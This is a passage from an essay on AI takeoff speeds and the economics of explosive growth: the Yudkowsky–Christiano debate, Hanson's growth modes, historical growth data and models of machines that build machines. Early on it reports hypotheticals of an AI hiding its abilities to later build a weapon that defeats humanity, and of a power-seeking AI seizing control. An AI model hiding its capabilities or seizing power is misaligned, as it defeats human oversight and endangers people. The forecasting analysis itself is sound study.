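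On the first part, Yudkowsky argues that regulation and bureaucracy already limit growth more than a shortage of ideas does. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little. Cheap robot builders won't help where it is illegal to build houses. He suggests that the company whose AI ends the world might also be able to make a proper self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

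An AI might also hide what it can do. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his account of the dispute. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less intelligent than it is. Economic growth during that year would be lower than the AI's real abilities could support.

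For the second part, Yudkowsky points to chimpanzees, which have perhaps 95 percent of our brain machinery but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. He also points to nuclear reactors, where a chain reaction dies out if each fission leads to 0.999 further fissions on average but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. A small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might make the same kind of difference.

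Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will try hard to make their systems useful at every stage. He expected that before any AI could make itself vastly more powerful in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have transformed the world. He thought that by the time AI contributes as much to AI research as people do, its impact would double in about a year, rather than in weeks. Alexander mostly agrees with him on this point. Coding assistants already helped researchers a little in 2022, and he saw no particular reason to expect a long stretch in which better AI brought no further benefit, followed by a leap to superintelligence.

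Christiano responded to the point about regulation by arguing that the world has plenty left to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. Growth in lightly regulated industries could double world output in four years even if hospitals and housing hardly changed. Suppose world output starts at 100, with these industries making up 6 and doubling every year while everything else grows 3 percent a year. After four years, those industries have grown from 6 to 96 and the rest from 94 to 106, so total output has doubled. This requires the fast-growing industries to keep up that pace and find buyers.

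Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or for some reason couldn't, and then one day started doing so. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI Impacts study, objects to the definition without assuming that progress is sudden. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence the future, and he thinks it could easily come before output accelerates. New products have to spread through the whole economy to raise world output, whereas an AI seeking power only has to deal with its opponents. Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output didn't really take off until around 1850.

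He also describes cases that the definition mislabels. In one, everyone can see AI improving for years, with many competing developers and plenty of alarming accidents, but deployment takes so long that growth leaps from 3 percent to 300 percent. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although people had years of warning. In another, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though people lost control near the beginning.

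According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products take much less time to develop than past technologies did and could be in use for months or years before a substantially better version existed. That may be true of software, but it doesn't rule out an early seizure of power, and Kokotajlo claims only that one could happen before growth accelerates. His examples are good reasons not to treat world output as a warning sign, but they don't show that Christiano was wrong to expect a four-year doubling.

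The way statisticians measure output causes a further problem. Suppose people spend half their income on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, while prices for the other half stay the same. Their income now buys 1.8 times as much of the old mix of goods. If AI had made the first half 10,000 times cheaper, their income would still buy just under twice as much. An AI system that does the second differs enormously in ability from one that does the first, but by this measure they look nearly the same.

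### What growth of 3 percent implies

Christiano suggested 10 percent growth in world output in a single year as a test that could come before any disaster. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. They couldn't find a similar early test for Yudkowsky's view, because the outcome that would confirm it is the end of the world.

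In its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, far below 10 percent, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*. AI is already contributing to growth, but mainly through companies' spending on chips and data centres. The IMF says it is not yet clear whether this spending will raise productivity, as Hou (2026) reports in *IMF: Global growth lowered to 3.1%* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

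The four-year doubling of world output that would mark a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense has not happened yet, and growth would have to rise about sixfold to produce it. This isn't evidence for a fast takeoff, because Yudkowsky would expect ordinary growth right up to the end, and Christiano would expect it for as long as AI is too weak or too new to change the whole economy.

Ordinary growth makes it harder to expect a takeoff that is both slow and early. If the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2031, a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling to finish by then, and so to start by January 2027. If the IMF's growth forecast for 2027 is right, output must then grow about 25 percent a year from 2028 to 2030. A forecaster who finds that implausible has to expect either a later one-year doubling or a fast takeoff.

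## What past jumps in economic growth suggest about the next one

The world economy's growth rate has risen enormously before, though it has never come close to 25 percent a year. The economist Robin Hanson uses two of those rises, at the start of farming and at the start of industry, to estimate how fast the economy would grow after a third. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into eras, or "growth modes", each with a steady doubling time. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, gives the round numbers that people usually quote.

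### From three doubling times to a fourth

Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. World output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.
2. Growth was fairly steady within each era and switched quickly to a much faster rate between eras.
3. The economy could switch again.
4. If it does, growth will speed up by about as much as it did the last two times.

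Farming cut the economy's doubling time from 250,000 years to 900, making growth about 278 times as fast. Industry cut it to 15 years, making growth another 60 times as fast. If the next jump matches the industrial one, the economy will double every three months (15 years divided by 60) and become 16 times as large in a year. If it matches the farming one, the economy will double about every 20 days (15 years divided by 278) and become about 300,000 times as large in a year.

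The article in IEEE Spectrum gives the new doubling time as "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from a starting doubling time of 15 years. Hanson may have started from 6.3 years, his estimate elsewhere of the doubling time industry will eventually reach. That gives 8 to 38 days.

Hanson has a rough explanation for these jumps. A fast-growing industry usually slows down once the size of the rest of the economy limits it, but very occasionally one transforms everything else and the whole economy speeds up. Some ways of growing may also be impossible until the economy is large or dense enough. Improving one sector wouldn't be enough, so Hanson thinks the most likely cause of another jump is machines that can do most human work, which he has modelled separately.

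### How much depends on the curve

Hanson fitted two curves to the same two million years of output. One adds four exponentials, and the other combines three in a more flexible way. They fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

| | Four exponentials added | Three combined flexibly |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
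| Next doubling time | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Growth over the twentieth century, forecast from data up to 1900 | 35-fold | 22-fold |

The first curve needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps in the growth rate, of about 15 times and 4 times. Another jump of either size would give a doubling time of one year or four years. Hanson prefers the second curve because the extra mode is hard to interpret, but output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, which the first curve forecast better. Hanson (1998), his announcement of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

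Two transitions are a tiny sample and allow only one test of whether jumps come in similar sizes. A forecaster in 1600 who expected the next jump to match farming's 278-fold speedup would have predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall from 900 years to 3.2. It fell to 15 years, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of almost five. Hanson gets a third jump by including the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, but he admits that brain size isn't directly comparable to economic output.

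His predicted dates have been less accurate. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 on his preferred curve. Both years had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Basing the count on the growth of brains instead gives a date in the 2070s.

Jumps of this size also can't continue for long. Another 278-fold jump, starting from a doubling time of 20 days, would have the economy doubling in under two hours. We can't tell from past growth rates whether the jumps have already stopped.

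### Where the ancient figures come from

Hanson takes most of his output figures from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which takes its population figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. He assumed the same relationship held earlier and used it to calculate income from population growth. His output figure for 1000 BC is therefore a population estimate multiplied by an income estimate that also comes from population. Most published population estimates are close together, but De Long warns that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

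The modern figures involve some judgement too. De Long "somewhat arbitrarily" added a fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. This adjustment shortens the doubling time of output between 1950 and 2000 from 17.7 years to 15.

The doubling time for foragers is much less certain. Hanson bases it on average population growth from about 10,000 early humans two million years ago to 4 million people at the start of farming, with one rough estimate in between. Kremer's figures imply a doubling time of at least 95,000 years for the last 190,000 years of foraging. If that is right, farming could have sped up growth by as little as about 100 times, and a similar jump today would give a doubling time of seven or eight weeks.

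### The case for smooth acceleration

Kremer used these population figures to support a theory in which growth accelerates without separate eras. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology at twice the rate. Following Malthus, Kremer also assumed that population grew until income fell back to subsistence, so better technology produced more people rather than richer ones. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the r = 2 equation behind von Foerster's doomsday.

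In his data, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Those rates imply doubling times of about 1,900 and 950 years, so growth sped up during an era in which Hanson treats it as steady.

Kremer's most original evidence depends less on ancient population counts. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Larger regions could hold more people, and so more inventors. When Europeans restored contact after 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions by land area, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. The match is decent evidence that a larger population helps technology advance, although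 larger regions also have more plants and animals to domesticate. It doesn't show that growth accelerated smoothly, because a larger population could also bring on a sudden jump sooner.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. Because of these shocks, one simulated history takes off before 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

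Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Roodman accepts that three such high results in a row suggest the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, as Hanson argues.

The smooth curves also have a poor record on dates. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), which argues that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of world growth, fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 1972. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola becomes infinite in 2004, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives 2052, plus or minus ten years. In Roodman's curve without the shocks, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times its 2019 level. That would require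 growth to average 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2037, but growth in 2026 is about 3 percent.

### Whether the data can decide

Ben Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to support Kremer's theory. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fits an equation in which the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power b. Kremer's simple theory predicts that b is 1, while exponential growth means b is 0. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimates that b is between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, though he puts little weight on this because the data are unreliable.

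Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of the critique, accepted that a modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the evidence that growth accelerated before 1500. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. If population had grown as fast before AD 1 as it did between AD 1 and 1500, it would have risen about 450-fold in those 10,000 years. It rose only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. But if the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, 50% more than in the table, the growth rate after AD 1 would imply a 30-fold rise over the earlier period. The actual rise would have been 64-fold, so growth would seem to have slowed down.

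This still doesn't support Hanson's view that history divides into eras of steady growth. Garfinkel suspects that growth before industry was mostly irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change. Even the rise in population after 1500 may owe a lot to the chance arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

Christiano replied that a series of three exponentials has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it's wrong. He also thinks the series fits growth since 1500 badly. Roodman objected that Hanson's curves describe growth as a function of the date, without explaining how the state of the economy in one century produces growth in the next. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't resolve the problems with the ancient data.

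The dispute matters less for whether growth could rise sharply again. Garfinkel thinks that someone who fully accepted the history of jumps should probably put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes an "ignorance perspective", in which one trusts none of the detailed models but still gives explosive growth some probability because growth has risen so much in the past. That reading of the evidence seems about right to me, but it doesn't provide a doubling time.

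### The slowdown since 1970

Growth has slowed since about 1970, which fits poorly with most of these accounts. In De Long's series without the allowance for new goods, output grew 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1970 and 3.4 percent from 1970 to 2000. At the 3.1 percent the IMF expects for 2026, output would double in about 23 years. Using 23 years instead of 15 in Hanson's calculation gives a doubling time of one to four and a half months after the next jump.

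A slowdown of this size is a bigger problem for his preferred curve than for the simple version of his argument, in which growth stays roughly constant until the next jump. On the preferred curve, the economy is still partway through the switch to industry, so growth should be rising. The curve puts the midpoint of that switch in 2020, when output should have been growing about 5.5 percent a year. De Long's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 points to the official figure.

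Kremer's theory attributes the slowdown in growth to people having fewer children once they become rich enough, so that better technology no longer produces more inventors. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. On this account, economic growth could accelerate again if something other than a rising birth rate supplied the inventors. Roodman's model has no such mechanism, and output since 1990 has been low compared with its simulations. Roodman can't tell whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

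If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, the slowdown needs no special explanation, since there was no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. Christiano agrees that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely, but he still expects acceleration to resume eventually.

### How long the switch would take

Hanson estimates the length of the transition separately from the growth rate that follows it. He observes that each earlier switch took much less time than output had previously taken to double. The switch to farming took a few thousand years, when output had been doubling every 250,000 years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries, when output had been doubling every 900 years. By that rule, the next switch should take well under 15 years, the current doubling time, which could mean anything from a few days to a decade.

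His preferred curve allows a more exact estimate. It combines the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The constant a measures how readily the new mode replaces the old. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and its a of 2.4 gives a sharp switch. The switch to industry was gradual, with an a of 0.094, as industry and farming helped each other.

Under this formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The time it takes for the new mode's weight to rise from 10 to 90 percent is 4.4 divided by the product of a and the difference between the two growth rates. The table applies this to the past transitions and to three versions of the next one. The last row uses Hanson's other curve, which adds the modes together, so a is 1.

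| Transition | New doubling time | a | Length of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| To farming | 909 years | 2.4 | 2,400 years |
| To industry | 6.3 years | 0.094 | 430 years |
| Next, as gradual as industry | 2.3 weeks | 0.094 | 3 years |
| Next, as sharp as farming | 2.3 weeks | 2.4 | 6 weeks |
| Next, from the other curve | 4 years | 1 | 35 years |

The switch would take longer than three years if measured from the first sign of change, because output is already doubling about every five months by the time the new mode has 10 percent of the weight. In Hanson's simulation of such a switch, growth first rises noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

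A transition to faster growth that took six weeks would be a hard takeoff, and one that took 35 years would be soft. The economy could end up doubling every 2.3 weeks after a transition of either six weeks or three years, depending on whether it resembles the transition to farming or to industry, and two examples are too few to settle which. Even a good estimate would only give the length of the change in economic growth, which may start well after AI reaches human level. Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent.

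The doubling time is more informative about what happens after the switch. Once output doubles every 20 days, it will double about 37 times in the two years a legislature might need to pass a law.

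## How machines that build machines change the growth rate

Hanson thought the most likely cause of another jump in growth was machines that can do most human work. Factories can make more machines but not more workers, so as long as machines need people to run them, the number of people limits how useful another machine is. Once machines can do that work too, the economy can grow about as fast as its machines can make more machines.

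### Growth with a fixed number of workers

Economists often describe production with an equation like this one:

Y = cK^(1/3)L^(2/3)

Y is a year's output, L is labour, and K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. The constant c is the level of technology. The exponent on capital is one third because roughly a third of income goes to the owners of capital and most of the rest to workers.

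If K and L both double, output doubles, since the economy could build and staff a copy of every workplace. If only K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent, because there are no additional workers to run the new machines. For example, a workshop that buys a second lathe for its only machinist will usually have one of the two standing idle. Doubling output without adding labor takes eight times as many machines.

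Suppose capital worth 100 produces 50 a year, 8 percent of capital wears out each year, and people reinvest 20 percent of output. In the first year they add 10 of new capital and lose 8 to wear, so the stock grows 2 percent. But each addition raises output by less than the one before, while wear rises in proportion to the stock. Growth stops once the stock is about 40 percent larger and output is 12 percent larger.

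Reinvesting more would raise growth only temporarily. If people reinvested 80 percent of output, output would rise to about 2.2 times its old level and then stop growing. They would consume the remaining fifth, a little over half of what they consumed before.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker more productive. That has added about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of full automation.

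### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose machines can do all the work in production. Building more machines then increases labour as well as capital, so doubling the machines doubles output. K now includes the robots and computers that do the work, along with the factories they work in. Each unit of K produces the same amount, a, however many units there are. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the growth rate is

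g = sa − d

Trammell and Korinek use the same equation and describe *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People may keep working, but their output stays roughly fixed while the machines' output grows, so human work matters less and less.

The table uses the same numbers as before, with a = 0.5 and d = 0.08.

| Share of output reinvested | New capital per 100 | Lost to wear | Growth rate | Doubling time |
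|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | 8 | 0% | Never |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 2% | 35 years |
| 50% | 25 | 8 | 17% | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 32% | 2.2 years |
| 100% | 50 | 8 | 42% | 1.7 years |

An automated economy that reinvests 80 percent of its output grows 16 times as fast as one that reinvests 20 percent, because the first 16 percent of output only replaces what wears out. At 20 percent, the automated economy grows no faster than a rich country does today, although its growth no longer fades. Machine labour therefore makes very fast growth possible, but only if somebody chooses to reinvest much of the output.

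They would have good reason to, because capital would earn a higher return. With a fixed workforce, another $100 of capital in this example adds about $17 a year to output, or $9 after subtracting wear, and the return falls as capital grows. Machine labour raises the gain to $50 a year, or $42 after wear, and keeps the return from falling.

Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns can also make people save less, since they don't need to put aside as much to be rich later. On the other hand, automation shifts income towards owners of capital, who currently save more than wage earners do. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output so that they don't fall behind their competitors. That seems plausible, but the equation doesn't guarantee it because it depends on people's choices, so the growth rate with everything reinvested is best treated as an upper limit.

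### Working out the speed limit

Nobody can look up the value of a, because no machine copies itself unaided. A robot arm needs steel, steelmaking needs ore and electricity, and mining the ore takes excavators, which need steel. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle imagine a factory that can make and assemble all of its own parts. Production spread across thousands of mines, mills and workshops is also self-replicating if together they can make everything they need without human labour.

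The economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to track these links with an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry. He calculated one for the American economy in 1941, according to Econlib's *Wassily Leontief*, and the work later won him a Nobel Prize. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives what Leontief (1973), in *Structure of the World Economy*, called its "cooking recipes". In the made-up world economy of that lecture, producing one unit of raw materials takes about 0.34 units of other goods and 0.29 units of labour.

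With enough recipes, a planner can trace an order for cars back to the steel it requires, then to the ore and power needed to make that steel, and so on through the economy. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries but describe the economy of 2017.

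Labour is an input that no industry in Leontief's table produces. For the rich countries in his model, he had to set the total amount of labour from outside the model because it depends on things like population growth. If machines did the work, labour would become another product with its own set of inputs, and natural resources would be the only input the economy couldn't produce.

John von Neumann calculated how fast an economy could grow if its industries made goods from one another, labour and natural resources could expand without limit, and people reinvested everything beyond the necessities of life. He presented the work at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945).

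These assumptions are odd for people, since no amount of food will double a workforce in two years. Economists have never agreed on the model's value. Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, quotes one who thought the paper was the most important article in mathematical economics, and another, Tjalling Koopmans, who admired its methods but thought it "not very good economics". The model suits robots much better, because they need electricity and spare parts, and factories can make as many robots as they have materials for. But it also assumes unlimited natural resources, which is as unrealistic now as it was in 1932.

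An economy with two industries is enough to show the method. One industry makes materials and the other makes machines. Producing one unit of materials a year uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires one machine in place. Producing one machine a year uses up 0.5 units of materials and requires 1.5 machines in place. Machines wear out at 7 percent a year, and people reinvest everything.

1. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 50 units of materials for the machine builders.
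2. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce 62.5 units to have 50 left over.
3. Producing the materials takes 62.5 machines and building the machines takes 150, or 212.5 in total.
4. About 15 of the 212.5 wear out each year, so the 100 new machines raise the stock by 85.

Adding 85 machines a year to 212.5 is 40 percent annual growth, which doubles the economy every 1.7 years. This 40 percent rate is the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest it can steadily grow if it reinvests all its output. The earlier equation gives the same rate. The 212.5 machines build 100 a year, so a is 0.47, and subtracting 0.07 for wear gives 0.40.

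To grow steadily at that rate, the economy needs 29 percent of its machines making materials and 71 percent making machines. If too many make materials, they produce a surplus that nobody can use until the economy builds more machine workshops. A real economy would take longer to correct its mix, because a blast furnace can't be converted to build machines.

Von Neumann's method also shows which recipes give the fastest growth. Suppose engineers find a way to build machines with only 1.2 machines in place instead of 1.5, but using a full unit of materials for each machine. The whole economy's growth falls from 40 percent to 34, because the materials industry needs twice as many machines for each new machine built, even though the method looks like an improvement to the workshop that adopts it. Von Neumann proved that the recipes determine a single greatest rate of expansion, although he noted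 that the rate can be negative if the recipes are bad enough.

In the example so far, the machines run themselves. If each machine also needs a robot to operate it, and the robot costs a fifth as much to build as the machine, growth falls to 32 percent. The cost of machine labour therefore matters, but growth stays fast as long as robots are cheap compared with the equipment they operate.

### Payback time and doubling time

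A machine's payback time is how long it takes to produce output worth its own cost. In the two-industry economy, 212.5 machines build 100 a year, so the payback time is about 2.1 years. If people reinvest continuously and nothing wears out, the growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, and the doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time. The doubling time here would then be 1.5 years, but wear lengthens it to 1.7.

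The economy can double before its machines have paid for themselves, because the first new machines start producing while the old ones are still paying off their cost.

This depends on new machines getting to work at once. Freitas and Merkle contrast machines that can start building as soon as they exist with Fibonacci's rabbits, which must mature for a period before they breed. The table shows growth from a single machine with a payback time of one year and no wear. Growth is smooth in the first row, as it would be in a large economy, while in the other rows each machine takes a full year to complete the next one.

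| When new capacity starts producing | Doubling time | Machines after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, as people reinvest the output | 0.69 years | 22,000 |
| When each new machine is complete | 1 year | 1,024 |
| One year after each new machine is complete | 1.44 years, in the long run | 144 |

Two economies with the same payback time can differ more than a hundredfold after ten years if their factories take different amounts of time to build and start up. A forecaster needs to know this delay to turn a payback time into a doubling time.

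A short payback time for one kind of machine can make the economy's possible growth look too fast, because the machine can only earn that much if it has a workplace. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot which works around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. Multiplying by 0.69 would give a doubling time of four weeks for the economy, but that counts only the cost of the robot. Suppose the robot needs $470,000 of buildings and equipment, and the whole set adds $400,000 of output a year. The set costs $500,000, so it pays for itself in 15 months, and the economy can't double in much less than ten months.

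*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* defines an industry's payback time as the time its capital takes to produce enough of the industry's output to replace that capital, including what goes into it indirectly. In the example, the payback time is 0.6 years for materials and 1.5 years for machine building. Even if materials were free, machine building would limit growth to about 60 percent a year after accounting for wear. Improving the industry with the longest payback time therefore raises growth the most, while improving one with a short payback time adds little.

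### One jump or continuing acceleration

The growth rate g stays the same as long as s, a and d do. When machines take over production, the economy's growth rate jumps and then stays at its new level. Adding more machines doesn't raise it, because the number that need replacing grows in proportion and each new machine still takes as many machines to build. Growth accelerates again only if a rises, which happens if machines become cheaper to build, work faster or need less equipment.

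*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, finds that the number of robots grows at a constant rate if their technology stays the same, and that this rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. When wear is included, the rate more than doubles. In the earlier example, with 80 percent reinvested, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 increases growth from 32 to 72 percent a year.

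The next table shows that example over time. In one column the machines never improve, and in the other each unit of capital produces 10 percent more every year.

| | Machines stay the same | Machines improve 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the machine stock at the start | 32% | 32% |
| After five years | 32% | 56% |
| After ten years | 32% | 96% |
| Time for output to rise tenfold | 7.2 years | 4.5 years |
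| Time for output to rise a thousandfold | 22 years | 10 years |

In the first few years, the two would be hard to tell apart from the machine stock alone. The difference matters most for large rises and is one reason published estimates vary so widely. Binder estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, assuming that technology stops improving after full automation, while Forethought suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks with much better technology.

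Growth in the second column keeps accelerating, but output never becomes infinite. A finite-time singularity requires a larger economy to improve its machines faster than a smaller one does. That could happen if the machines also do the research.

### Hanson's estimate of the jump

Three years after his study of past growth, Hanson estimated the size of a single jump in the growth rate in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Human labour has a weight of 25 percent in his production equation, ordinary computers 2 percent and all other capital 50 percent. These weights add up to 77 percent, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71 percent. Hanson chose a total below 100 percent to keep his estimates low.

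Under that assumption, machine labour can't sustain growth unless technology keeps improving, because each doubling of the inputs brings in less than the last. Hanson assumed that computer prices would keep halving every two years and that general technology would improve 1 percent a year.

Before machines can replace workers, cheaper computers have little effect on growth, because computers have a weight of only 2 percent in production. Once machines can replace workers, the falling price applies to labour as well, and that weight rises to 27 percent. Annual growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Growth then stays at 45 percent even though computers keep improving, because diminishing returns offset the gains. Better machines are therefore necessary but not sufficient for growth to keep accelerating.

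The result is quite sensitive to the weights. Raising them all by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months, even though Hanson lowers the growth of general technology to keep the economy's starting growth rate about the same. If a few jobs stay exclusively human, the doubling time is 27 months.

Hanson also tried a version in which people and machines learn by doing, so that technology improves with total production. The change in growth is then much larger. When the weight on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end. It seems unlikely that automating 4 percent of labour's contribution would have this effect in the real economy. The version does show that growth could keep accelerating without brilliant machine scientists, since ordinary experience in factories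 could be enough. Hanson used fixed rates of improvement for his main estimates.

He also roughly estimated how long the transition would take. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to three-quarters in four years. Measured by elapsed time, that part of the takeoff would be soft, although by the end the economy would be doubling every year and a half.

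### What changes when machines also do the research

Trammell and Korinek compare automating production with automating research and development. Like the equation above, most of their models of automated production have constant returns, so doubling the machines doubles output. With fixed technology, automating production raises the exponential growth rate once. If technology keeps improving at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising, even if every researcher is human.

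Natural resources can limit that acceleration to a single jump in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of world income below 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent and machines supply all the labour, each 1 percent of annual technological improvement supports growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when the number of workers is fixed. The growth rate is more than ten times as high, but it stays constant. Without technological improvement, growth would eventually stop.

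Automating only the research has less certain effects. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, and one estimate that Trammell and Korinek use implies that technology improves in the long run at only a third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows. If machines did the research but people still did the production, that fraction would rise to a half. With the population growing 1 percent a year, technology would improve 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. Progress could still be much faster at first, as companies put more computers to work on research, and this burst might last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else.

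If machines both build machines and do research, the two feedback loops combine. More machines do more research, which makes machines easier to build, so their number grows even faster. Trammell and Korinek show that growth in their main model of this case is hyperbolic, no matter how quickly ideas become harder to find. It follows the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, where A is now the stock of machines.

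The exponent r needn't be much above 1. If doubling the number of researchers makes technology improve twice as fast, and the one-third estimate is right, r is about 1.25 once the process is well under way. The machine stock then has to grow sixteenfold for its growth rate to double, compared with twofold when r = 2. So a hyperbolic curve can look much like an ordinary exponential for several doublings.

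Research may also hit a limit that more machines can't remove, such as experiments that must happen one after another. Technology would then improve at some maximum rate, and growth would accelerate without a singularity, as in the column of improving machines. Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely any of these cases is. In data up to 2025, they found no sign that the change had begun, since machines still complemented workers overall and growth wasn't rising.

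## Estimates of how fast an automated industry could double

No economy has ever run without workers, so estimates of how fast such an economy could grow have to start from what machines cost and produce today. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made one in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from May 2025, and Damon Binder made a much more detailed one in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026. Both conclude that an industry run entirely by AI and robots could double in about a year with present technology.

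Both also assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That seems fair, and it applies to Davidson and Hadshar too.

### A tenfold gain before the robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate office work before manual work, partly because there is far more data on office work. For a while, people would still do the physical work, with AI directing them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise them on the spot. AI might also replan whole factories.

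*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold if AI directed human workers. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and the top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. People who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

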